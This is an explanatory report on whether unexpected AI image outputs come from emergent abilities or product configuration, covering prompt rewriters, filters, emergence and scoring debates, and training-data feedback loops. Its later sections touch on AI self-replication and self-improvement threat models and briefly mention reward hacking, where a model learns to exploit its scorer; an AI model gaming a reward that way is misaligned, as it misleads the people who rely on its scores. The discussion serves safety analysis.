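# Is an AI image system's unexpected behaviour an emergent capability or a configuration bug?

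## The question and the parts of an image system

An AI image system, such as ChatGPT's image feature or Google's Imagen service, is a product that turns a written request, sometimes with pictures attached, into a new picture. Sometimes the result includes something the user didn't ask for, such as a stranger in the background or a celebrity. People disagree about whether such a picture is proof of machine creativity or a glitch.

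An emergent capability is an ability that appears with more scale or training, and that nobody programmed or predicted from smaller or earlier models. A configuration bug is a setting, instruction or connection that makes a system behave in a way its makers didn't intend, without changing the trained network. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know which part of the system produced the behaviour, but a screenshot shows only the request and the result. In this report, the image model is the trained network that turns text, other images or noise into a picture. The image system is the whole product, including everything that runs before and after that network.

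### One request, step by step

OpenAI's developer guide to its image generation tool uses the example of a request for a picture of a gray tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The request goes first to a chat model, the language model that holds the conversation. This model receives the user's message, the earlier turns and any attached pictures. It then either gives an ordinary reply or calls the image tool to create a new picture or edit an existing one. At this stage, users control only their own words. OpenAI trains the chat model, and a developer who builds an app on OpenAI's interface chooses which chat model to use and can force it to call the image tool.

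The chat model also automatically rewrites the prompt before it reaches the image model. In OpenAI's example, the original prompt left open which animal wore the scarf and included nothing about mood. The chat model put the scarf on the otter and added a request for cute, friendly animals in a "warm, heartwarming style". If a user found the resulting image oddly sentimental, the cause would be the chat model's rewriting.

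Google runs a similar rewriter in front of Imagen. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, it is on by default for several versions, and customers can switch it off. In Google's example, the rewriter expands an 18-word request for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh, to more than a hundred words. Because the request is for two pictures, the rewriter writes two different paragraphs, one with a tuxedo and one with a black jacket.

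The next part is the input filter, which passes or blocks the text and any attached pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes two layers. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policy before it goes to the image model, and a second model, trained for safety, then examines all the text and images that reach the image tool. OpenAI writes the policy, but developers can choose between a standard setting and a less restrictive one, which OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes comparable fields for Google's customers, including one that governs pictures of people.

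The image model receives whatever the earlier steps let through. Customers can choose between models, but they cannot change a model's weights, the numbers set during training, unless the company publishes them.

The sampler is the procedure that runs the image model's network repeatedly and builds one finished picture from its successive outputs. It takes in the settings and a source of randomness. Engineers choose the procedure, and some services let customers set the random seed, a number that makes the sampler repeat the same random choices. *Imagen API*, a copy of Google's reference manual, says the seed does not work while the prompt rewriter is on, because the rewriter produces a new prompt each time. A sampler can also change what appears in a picture without any change to the weights. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on the image model the company added to ChatGPT that year,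 describes one such case. When a classifier flagged a finished picture as racy, the system resubmitted the prompt with a special marker, and the sampler then steered away from images likely to set off the classifier.

The last part is the output filter, which checks the finished picture and releases or withholds it under rules the company sets. When a filter blocks a request, OpenAI's error message to developers can identify the stage as input or output, or in rare cases as "unknown". Few other parts of the system give outsiders such a clear record of which part acted.

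### How the image model makes a picture

Many image models work by diffusion. Training starts from a real picture, to which a computer adds a little random noise, then a little more, until only static remains. In the usual notation each step is

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_{t−1} is the picture before the step, x_t is the picture after it, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise is added at step t. The network receives a noisy picture, its caption and the step number, and estimates the noise. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the weights to bring the next estimate closer to the actual noise. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, credits Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues with the first image diffusion model and later work by Ho and colleagues with popularizing the method.

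To generate an image, the system runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, the sampler removes some of it, and these steps repeat until a clean picture is left. The prompt guides every estimate, and the weights supply details it doesn't specify, such as the light, the background or the age of a face. The system produces a picture even when the request makes no sense.

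Some current systems instead treat a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of visual codes. In this method, called autoregressive generation, a network predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation* (2026) describes next-token prediction for discrete codes and stepwise noise removal for continuous ones, both based on the same way of encoding pictures. In either case, a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

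OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was a diffusion model, but the company calls the image generator in GPT-4o autoregressive, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*. OpenAI's GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 also produce image tokens first, and a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 272 tokens at low quality and 4,160 at high quality. Some systems combine the two methods. In *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), a language model predicts 729 tokens for a picture of 384 by 384 pixels, and a diffusion model then uses the language model's internal states to fill in the fine detail.

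These designs make it harder to tell which part did what. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is built into the language model and can draw on everything the model has learned. A surprising detail in an image may therefore come from text in the model's training data. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) adds reasoning and live web search, so the detail may also come from a web page the system has just retrieved.

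### What the model can do, what it tends to do and what the product allows

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a named politician and the product refuses. The refusal shows the deployed policy, which is the set of rules the product applies to the model through hidden instructions, rewriting, filters, refusals and access limits. It shows very little about the model's capability, which is what the model can produce under some input or modest intervention, whether or not it does so in normal use. Separate from both is the model's default behaviour, which is what it tends to produce when the input leaves the choice open.

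OpenAI found that an early prototype of DALL·E 3 could reliably draw public figures on request, which is a capability. The prototype also sometimes drew a real person when the prompt was as vague as "a famous pop-star", which is default behaviour, since the user had named nobody. Before launch, OpenAI added a policy. ChatGPT refused some requests, a blocklist blocked names, and a classifier checked finished pictures for famous faces. The rewriter also removed names, changing a test prompt about Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii to one about "a political leader" there.

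The launched model evidently kept the ability to draw recognisable public figures, at least for some faces. Tests of the prototype alone cannot show this, because OpenAI may have changed the weights before launch. But the launched product still produced a few public figures when OpenAI tried prompts chosen to produce them, and outside testers got recognisable people by describing them without giving the name. Describing someone this way is a simple form of elicitation, which means any method of bringing out a capability that ordinary prompts do not show. OpenAI used a more unusual form to test how well ChatGPT Images 2.5 answers exam questions, which ordinary use would hardly reveal. The company took biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and its final answer, and graded the answer in the picture.

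Policy can also change while the capability stays the same. In March 2025, when GPT-4o's image generator went live, OpenAI's head of model behaviour announced a shift away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas. According to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, the company chose to let public figures opt out of being depicted by its models. A user who had previously met only refusals might well have mistaken the first portrait of a politician for a new capability, when in that respect only the policy had changed.

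### What counts as a bug

Specialists in dependable computing began work on a common vocabulary for such problems in 1980. The 2004 version, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes three things that people loosely call bugs. A failure is an event in which the service that reaches the user departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. An error may not cause a failure, because a later part of the system may catch it.

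OpenAI noticed that an early version of DALL·E 3 drew mostly young, white and female people when a prompt didn't specify their appearance, so it tuned ChatGPT's prompt rewriting to describe people in more varied terms. In one example, about a kingdom of tiny potato kings, the rewritten prompt placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. The fault was an instruction that applied too broadly, the error was the altered prompt, and the failure was a picture that included people nobody had requested. The image model's weights played no part in the mistake, since the model drew what the prompt described.

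Even here the verdict depends on a judgement about purpose. Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as what the system is meant to do, and they allow that the specification may itself be wrong, which people may notice only after the damage. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and a user who liked the human courtiers would see no failure. Their scheme also includes deliberate faults, in which a developer makes a choice and learns from its consequences that it was a bad one. The fault in the potato kingdom is closer to this than to a typing mistake.

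The scheme is hard to apply to learned behaviour. Someone wrote each line of an ordinary program to do a particular job, so a reviewer can check the line against that job. Training sets all the weights of an image model together, to lower an average score over a great many examples, so no single weight has an intended value to check it against. OpenAI found, for instance, that DALL·E 3 often drew blind people with something over their eyes and deaf people with something over their ears. Most people would call that a failure, but there is no faulty line to point to, and the training may have worked exactly as designed on pictures and captions that contained the same cliché.

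A fault can still originate in something people wrote, such as a filter on the training data. When OpenAI prepared the training data for DALL·E 3, it relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent images and relied more on narrow ones. Women were over-represented in the sexual images that the filters removed, so OpenAI expected the change to reduce the model's bias against generating women. An engineer can inspect and correct such a filter, but can see its effect on the weights only in the pictures the model generates.

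### Four candidate causes

A surprising picture may have any of several causes. The model may have acquired an ability that nobody set out to teach it. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0, a bioweapons expert judged a few of its pictures accurate enough that they might help a novice, which hints at knowledge well beyond drawing. That system also has reasoning and web search, however, so the knowledge may not be in the image model itself. The cause may instead be a habit produced by the training data or the training goal, like the covered eyes. Or the input may lack something the model needs, so that it fills the gap itself, as when a user asks it to restore a photo but forgets to attach it.

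Unexpected behaviour may also come from a product setting. For example, in an earlier copy of the Imagen documentation, Google Cloud warned that one fast version of the model might give poor results when a customer combined a complex prompt with automatic rewriting, and the remedy was to turn the rewriting off.

Several causes can act at once. A request for "a famous pop-star" produces a recognisable singer only if the prompt leaves the name open and the model has learned the singer's face. The user then sees the image only if the filters let it through.

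## What "emergent" and "runaway" would mean for an image model

People who call a strange picture "emergent" may mean that the ability behind it appeared as models grew, that nobody programmed that ability, or only that they didn't expect the picture. Each claim needs different evidence. The first has a testable definition, which comes from work on language models.

### Emergence as a claim about scale

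Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They measure size mainly by the computation used in training, and also by the number of parameters (weights). On a graph of score against size, an emergent ability appears as a long flat stretch, where models do little better than guessing, followed by a steep climb. Someone who extrapolated from the small models alone would wrongly predict that the large ones would fail.

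Addition is a typical case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit sums on which a model with six billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Even experts can misjudge why a model of a given size fails at a task. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the same test without the design changes they had suggested, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to its greater scale. They also warn that no ability requires a fixed scale, since a smaller model trained on better data may acquire it too.

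To show this kind of emergence in an image model, a researcher would need to give the same prompts to a series of models that differ in little besides size or training, and score their pictures in the same way. A user of a finished product sees only one model. When the company replaces it, the user can compare old pictures with new ones, but the prompt rewriter, sampler and filters may have changed too.

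### Unprogrammed, or merely unexpected

Some researchers use "emergent" for any ability that a model's makers did not explicitly train it to have. Krakauer and colleagues found the word used this way for abilities such as legal reasoning and making analogies. This meaning is too broad to be useful for an image model. Training set all of the model's weights, so nobody programmed it to draw a cat, and every picture it makes would count as emergent.

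Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems whose complexity arises from many simple parts, such as molecules in a fluid, from systems that absorb structured information from outside. Language models belong to the second kind, and the more of an ability the training data already contain, the weaker the case for calling it emergent. The same reasoning applies to image models. If a model was trained on many photographs of shop signs, there is less reason to call its ability to produce lettering emergent, even if no engineer planned for it to learn this.

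How surprising an image seems depends on what the viewer is used to. Someone who last used an image product in 2023 may be astonished by a neat page of text that a regular user barely notices. Volume also produces surprises. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At that rate, an oddity that occurs in one image in a million would appear 4,000 times a week, and people are more likely to share those images than ordinary ones. An unexpected image is a good reason to investigate, but it can't prove that a model has crossed a threshold.

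### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models. A model may improve steadily at each part of a task, but a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer won't show the improvement until the model gets nearly all the parts right.

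For example, suppose an image model draws each letter of a word in a picture correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets every letter of a ten-letter word right is then p^10.

| Chance that each letter is right (p) | Average wrong letters in a ten-letter word | Three-letter word all right | Ten-letter word all right | Thirty-letter line all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
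| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Between p = 0.80 and p = 0.95, accuracy on single letters rises by less than a fifth, but the chance of spelling a ten-letter word correctly rises more than fivefold. A user who tried such a word a few times on each model might conclude that the newer one had suddenly learned to spell.

The independence assumption is probably false for real pictures. A model that has learned a common word as a whole is likely to get all its letters right, and a smudge can spoil several neighbouring letters at once. When mistakes cluster like this, more words are perfect than the p^10 formula would give. The share of perfect words can be as high as p, if the model draws each word either perfectly or with every letter wrong. At p = 0.80 the share could therefore be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.80, and the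 more the mistakes cluster, the smaller the artificial jump. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that independence does not hold for language models either, but defend the formula as an approximation whose curves resemble the published ones.

Their version adds the size of the model. For a model with N parameters, they suppose that the average loss per token, which measures how little probability the model gave to the right token, falls as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

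p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and the chance of getting n tokens right in a row is about p^n. Both curves are smooth. The second looks abrupt when n is large and the graph's horizontal axis multiplies the model's size by ten at each mark.

Applying the same arithmetic in reverse makes the addition results less dramatic. If the answers have three digits and errors are independent, whole-answer scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracy of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The biggest gain also falls across the widest gap in model size, and results from these three models can't show how accuracy changed within that gap.

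Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement, although the models' outputs were the same. Because a short test can easily miss a success rate of one in a thousand, they also generated more test questions, and found that even the small models beat chance on whole answers.

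They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output exactly matches the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the right option as most probable.

Their last experiments tried to produce abrupt jumps in the abilities of vision models, which to their knowledge nobody had seen. They trained autoencoders, small networks that compress a picture through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as they widened the layer. When they instead counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" appeared suddenly at a certain size. They got a similar jump from networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a whole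 run of characters was right. None of these networks draws from a written prompt, but the jump depends on the scoring and could be produced just as well in one that does.

People often judge generated pictures by an all-or-nothing rule. They count a hand with six fingers or a sign with one wrong letter as a failure, however close the model came. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had measured whether human judgement has such thresholds. If it does, steady progress in an image model will feel sudden to the public. The model's usefulness may also increase suddenly, since people don't want to print a poster with a spelling mistake.

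### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, noting that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores looked flat. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. When they re-marked the answers of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

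*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also used continuous metrics but still found a threshold. At points throughout training, it tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one English and one Chinese. Performance, measured by both the Brier score and the probability of the right answer, stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve. The paper therefore proposes defining emergence by loss instead of model size. Since loss usually falls predictably with scale, a developer who knew the threshold could estimate when a future model would reach it. An ability might then appear abruptly but predictably, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the mirage argument is mainly about unpredictability.

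*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) provides a stronger counterexample. It studies an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. A smaller model lacks the layers it needs, however its answers are scored. This shows that real thresholds can exist, but not that any particular jump in a commercial model is one of them.

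Other apparent jumps also fit the scoring explanation well. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 training operations, then rose sharply. Yet the last step in one group of problems was a simple division, which doesn't require a giant model. The paper suggests that small errors accumulate from step to step, as they do from letter to letter in a long word.

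Whether abilities really appear suddenly is still disputed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores, uses continuous internal measures instead, and still reports abrupt changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no score but climbs steadily under a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The evidence doesn't justify accepting or dismissing jumps in general, and almost all of it concerns language models. Anyone who claims a jump in an image model should at least rescore the same pictures with a measure that gives partial credit.

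Krakauer and colleagues would set a different standard. In the sciences of complex systems, they argue, emergence means that a system has organised itself so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. Engineers, for example, can predict the flow of water without following each molecule. An abrupt change is neither necessary for emergence nor proof of it. Nothing emerges when a half-written program fails until the programmer adds the last loop, even though it may then work perfectly.

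They would therefore reserve the word for an ability that rests on a new, compact structure inside the network. One possible example comes from a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal map of the board in this model, although the evidence that the model relies on the map is weak. An image model might similarly hold a compact representation of depth and use it to place objects in a scene. By this standard, a picture alone can't prove emergence. Researchers have to examine the network or run experiments on how image models gain abilities.

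### What a runaway process needs

A process runs away when each step's output makes the next step larger. The simplest formula for this is

x_{t+1} = g · x_t

where x is the quantity that is supposed to grow, t counts the steps and g is the gain. After t steps, x is g^t times its starting value. With a gain of 1.1, fifty steps multiply it by about 117. With a gain of 0.9, fifty steps reduce it to about half a percent of where it began. The howl of a microphone held too close to its loudspeaker is a familiar example of a gain above one, and it stops growing only when the amplifier reaches its limit.

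For an AI system to run away, it must retain some state from one step to the next, and its outputs must affect its own abilities or resources, such as its weights, computing power or number of copies. The effect must also grow each time this loop repeats. Anyone who claims a process is running away should say which quantity is growing, because a loop can increase one quantity while shrinking another.

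An image model runs a loop even when it makes one picture in a single call, because diffusion and autoregressive models both build on their own unfinished output. Mistakes can accumulate in this loop, but engineers decide when it ends, and a half-finished picture doesn't give the model new abilities or resources. Generating a picture also doesn't change the model's weights, and the next call starts from scratch, so repeated calls don't make the model more capable.

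A conversation retains some state between requests. If a user asks for a series of edits, the product may use each picture as the starting point for the next, and a small flaw can grow over several rounds. This loop affects the next picture but doesn't change the model's abilities, and it ends when the user stops asking for edits.

### Loops that researchers have built

Researchers have deliberately created a feedback loop by training new image models on the output of earlier ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2023) compared three versions of this loop. In the first, each generation of models learned only from pictures made by its predecessors. The second added a fixed set of real pictures, and the third added fresh real pictures at every generation.

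Without enough fresh real data, either the quality or the variety of the pictures fell from one generation to the next. A fixed set of real pictures only delayed the decline. Alemohammad and colleagues also imitated how people pick the best-looking results, by sampling in a way that favoured quality over variety. This could keep quality up, but variety then fell faster. In a series of face-generating models, faint cross-hatched marks became stronger with each generation, so the loop amplified a defect while the models got worse overall.

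*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports a similar decline in language models and in simpler statistical models, including one that draws handwritten digits. Rare cases disappeared first. Later generations of the models produced a narrow range of outputs that bore little resemblance to the original data.

Repeatedly fitting a bell curve to its own output shows why variety tends to shrink. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to the brightness of n pictures, using their average and their variance, a measure of spread. It generates n new brightness values from that curve, and the next model fits a curve to those. The standard estimate measures spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does, so on average it comes out at (1 − 1/n) times the true variance. This factor is the gain of a feedback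 loop, and it is below one. With 100 pictures the gain is 0.99, and after 100 generations the expected variance has fallen to about 37% of its original value.

Something like this loop exists outside the laboratory. OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 partly on publicly available internet data and material that users provide or generate. Since people post generated pictures online, some of the output of earlier models probably returns as training data. But each round requires people to prepare and pay for a new training run, and they can add real pictures or discard bad ones. They can also train a model on scores for its pictures, although a rising score may only mean that the model has learned to exploit the scorer, which is called reward hacking.

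Another kind of loop passes content between models without changing their weights. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (*Patterns*, December 2025), describes one. An image model, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers ran 700 chains for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven randomness settings.

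Whatever the starting prompt, the chains drifted towards the same 12 or so subjects, including stormy lighthouses, city scenes at night and palatial interiors. The researchers called the result "visual elevator music". The pictures still looked polished but mainly lost variety. The chains may have converged because each caption drops unusual details and the image model fills the gaps with common ones. That is more likely than the system having developed a preference for lighthouses, which someone who saw only the last few rounds might suspect.

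### Self-replication and the newer products

OpenAI's 2023 system card for the image system DALL·E 3 mentions self-replication in a footnote about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour before a launch. OpenAI wrote that this work did not focus on tool use, on interactions between systems, or on "emergent risky properties" such as a system copying itself, because it judged that DALL·E 3 made little difference to those dangers.

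The footnote records a decision about what to test. It is not evidence that DALL·E 3 could copy itself, and OpenAI did not present it as an experimental result ruling that out. The decision was reasonable, because a system would have to obtain its own weights, move them to another computer and run them there to replicate. An image model that returns a picture and stops cannot do any of this.

Newer products do more than turn a prompt into a picture. The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 reasons through a task, carries information across several steps, and searches the web for outside material. It can also make several pictures from one request. None of this changes the image model's weights, so a longer task gives the system more information to use but does not make the model more capable for the next user.

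In the April 2026 system card for that product, OpenAI argued that image models cannot create and run code in a way that would let them scale up cyberattacks or enable AI self-improvement. It therefore had no evidence of meaningful risk in either area. By September, in the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI applied this argument only to self-improvement. For cybersecurity, it relied on a test in which the model drew its answers to exam questions as images, and the results stayed below the company's "High" threshold. Testing the ability directly is safer than relying on the fact that the output is an image, because an image can contain readable code that another program can transcribe and run.

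OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, which covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. The main features OpenAI announced for it in November 2026 are faster generation, animated GIFs and more precise editing, none of which lets the model alter itself. But Images 2.6 is also available in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs code, so the argument about what image models cannot do applies to only one part of that system.

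If any part of the system were to improve itself, it would far more plausibly be the language model that plans the work and writes the code than the image model it calls on for illustrations. OpenAI assesses that risk separately for its language models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but finds that none reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) again includes separate self-improvement evaluations.

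## How image models acquire abilities nobody programmed

To show that an ability appeared during training, researchers need to know what was in the training data and test the model at many stages. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial product. The clearest evidence therefore comes from small diffusion models. Researchers can train these many times on pictures simple enough that they can list every combination of features the training data includes and every one it leaves out.

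### Why combinations appear suddenly

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on pictures of single shapes that varied in three ways: circle or triangle, large or small, red or blue. The training pictures showed only the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one feature, leaving out four of the eight possible combinations. Each picture came with three digits for its features instead of a caption, so misread text could not explain a failure. The researchers then asked the models to generate the four missing combinations. The hardest was the small blue triangle, which differs in at least two features from every shape in the training set.

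The models first learned the combinations they had seen, then unseen combinations that differed from those by one feature, and finally the small blue triangle. They got shapes and sizes roughly right by the fourth pass through the training data, but they drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. They learned to draw the unseen one-feature combinations in blue around the twentieth pass. They learned the small blue triangle only around the fortieth, when their score on it rose abruptly.

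The jump comes from how Okawa and colleagues calculated the score. They trained three classifiers to judge the shape, size and colour of each generated picture, then multiplied the three probabilities. The models mastered shape and size early but colour later, so the low probability for colour kept the score low until then. When the researchers added the three results instead, progress looked smooth.

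The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-letter word, and it invites the same objection about scoring. But Okawa and colleagues consider the smooth curve the misleading one. A small red triangle has two of the three requested attributes, but it doesn't satisfy a request for a small blue triangle. Scoring also doesn't fully explain the change, because the colour classifier on its own shows that the models learned to change the colour late. They couldn't draw a small blue triangle for most of the training, but eventually learned to do so without ever having seen an example.

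A simple formula gives the general pattern. Suppose a task needs n separate skills, and at each training step the model has a probability p of acquiring any skill it still lacks. If the skills are independent and the model never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, the chance of having one given skill after 20 steps is 64%, but the chance of having all ten is about 1%. These chances rise to 90% and 35% after 45 steps, and to 99% and 91% after 90 steps. The ten-skill task takes only about twice as long as the one-skill task to reach 90%, but its chance of success stays near zero for the first part of that time.

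The model also needed enough training examples of certain kinds. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for it to start learning to change colour, but it started learning to change shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a critical level. When the only small shape in the training set was a triangle, the model drew small triangles even when the researchers asked for small circles. Fine-tuning, or further training on a few added examples, did not fix this, and some of the added examples overwrote what the model had already learned.

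Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the fruit flies and mice used in neuroscience, where experiments can suggest hypotheses about people but not settle them. They repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three features. The order of learning held only partly, because the model learned one unseen combination before it had learned the ones in its training set. They attribute this to an imbalance between women and men in the data.

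### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In those experiments, a model counted as having an ability once it responded correctly to a request. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) asked whether the ability might exist before that point. They trained a model on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, and tested it on small blue circles.

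They followed the model's progress in what they call concept space. In this experiment, it is a graph with one axis for how often the model gets the colour right and another for how often it gets the size right. As training continues, the results for small blue circles move across the graph towards the corner where both are right.

The shape of this path depends on the concept signal, which measures how strongly a picture changes when one feature changes. In symbols, if G turns a list of features z into a picture, the signal for feature i is

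σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|

The researchers could weaken a feature's signal by making the red and blue more alike or the two sizes less different. The model learned a feature faster when its signal was stronger, probably because errors in that feature raised the training loss more. If size had the stronger signal, the model at first produced small red circles when asked for small blue ones, because those were the closest match in the training set. On a plot of size against colour, its outputs moved towards the small red corner and then turned sharply towards the small blue one.

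At the turn, the model was still drawing the wrong picture. Park and colleagues suspected that it had already learned to separate colour from size, but that the request was failing to activate this ability. To test this, they used copies of the model saved throughout training. In some tests, they added or subtracted the component for a feature, such as "blue", inside the network. In others, they exaggerated the request, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

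Both methods produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps onwards in all five training runs. Ordinary requests worked only after about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they never did. The researchers also took the part of the finished network that interprets the request and put it into earlier copies, which then began to succeed at about the same point as with the other two methods. So the model first learned to draw the combination, and later learned to connect the request to it. Neither the training loss nor the ordinary accuracy curve showed when the model became able to draw the combination.

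The gap between a model gaining an ability and showing it on request can be much wider with photographs. In a test on CelebA, the model had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat". It still didn't produce the combination on request after two million training steps, but changing its internal activity brought it out from about half a million steps onward.

Incomplete captions can also hide an ability. As Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from more of the captions for red triangles, the model began to treat red as part of what a triangle is, and requests for blue triangles produced purple ones and eventually red ones. The researchers compare this with a well-known image model that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. With "red" removed from half of the red-triangle captions, three of five runs still failed on ordinary requests after 2,000 steps, while exaggerated requests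 worked after about 1,000.

In a separate study, *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) found a similar gap with a different method. They used pictures of one coloured shape partly hidden behind another, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square", and had 1,000 pictures for each of 54 combinations. To steer a model, they froze its weights and used example pictures of the target to find a vector (a fixed list of numbers). They added this vector either to the encoded prompt or to the network's middle layer while it generated an image.

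With balanced data and full captions, prompting and steering through the encoded prompt both succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers then damaged the data in three ways:

- **Rare features.** Success fell gradually as a feature became rarer, then sharply once it appeared in less than about 1% of the pictures. When no training picture had a square in front, prompts for one failed completely, but steering through the encoded prompt still worked more than half the time.
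- **Tied features.** When the rear shape was blue if and only if it was a circle, steering could often separate the two features and prompting could not.
- **Missing captions.** Steering helped a little, but average success fell below 30% when the captions described fewer than two of the four features.

Steering also improved pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. It made a person walk left, which the prompt alone had failed to do, and produced a rainbow in shades of grey.

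These results support defining capability as more than what ordinary prompts show. However, the steering vector comes from pictures of the very thing the researchers want the model to draw, so some of the information may come from the vector and not the model. The exaggerated colour request in Park and colleagues' experiment is cleaner evidence because it gives the model no examples. Steering also worked less well with poor captions, so it cannot simply force any picture out of any network.

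### Skills that arrive in order in large models

Large models show similar patterns, but researchers have less control over the causes. Larger versions of Parti, Google's 2022 image model, drew lettering better. Park and colleagues also reproduce an example from Yu and colleagues, in which a model learned to draw an astronaut, then a horse, and only at a larger size an astronaut riding a horse. This fits the account from the small models, because drawing the last image requires both objects and a relation between them. Sample pictures alone can't show whether such a change was abrupt.

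The best-documented case is BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok) that interprets and generates pictures. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call an ability emerging if it is absent early in training and present later. To see when each skill developed, they tested copies of BAGEL saved during training and recorded how many trillion tokens it took to reach 85% of its best score.

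| Skill | Training needed to reach 85% of best score (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| Understanding pictures | 0.18 |
| Generating pictures from text | 0.68 |
| Ordinary editing | 2.64 |
| Editing that needs reasoning | 3.61 |

The last skill is handling requests that the model has to work out before drawing. One example in the paper is a request for a statue surrounded by "the national flower of the country that invented sushi". Before about 3.5 trillion tokens of training, BAGEL tended to return the original picture almost unchanged. Later versions made sensible edits, and the score rose from 15 to 45 out of 100. Correct spelling also came late. In the sample pictures, the model learned to write "hello" and "BAGEL" somewhere between 1.5 and 4.5 trillion tokens.

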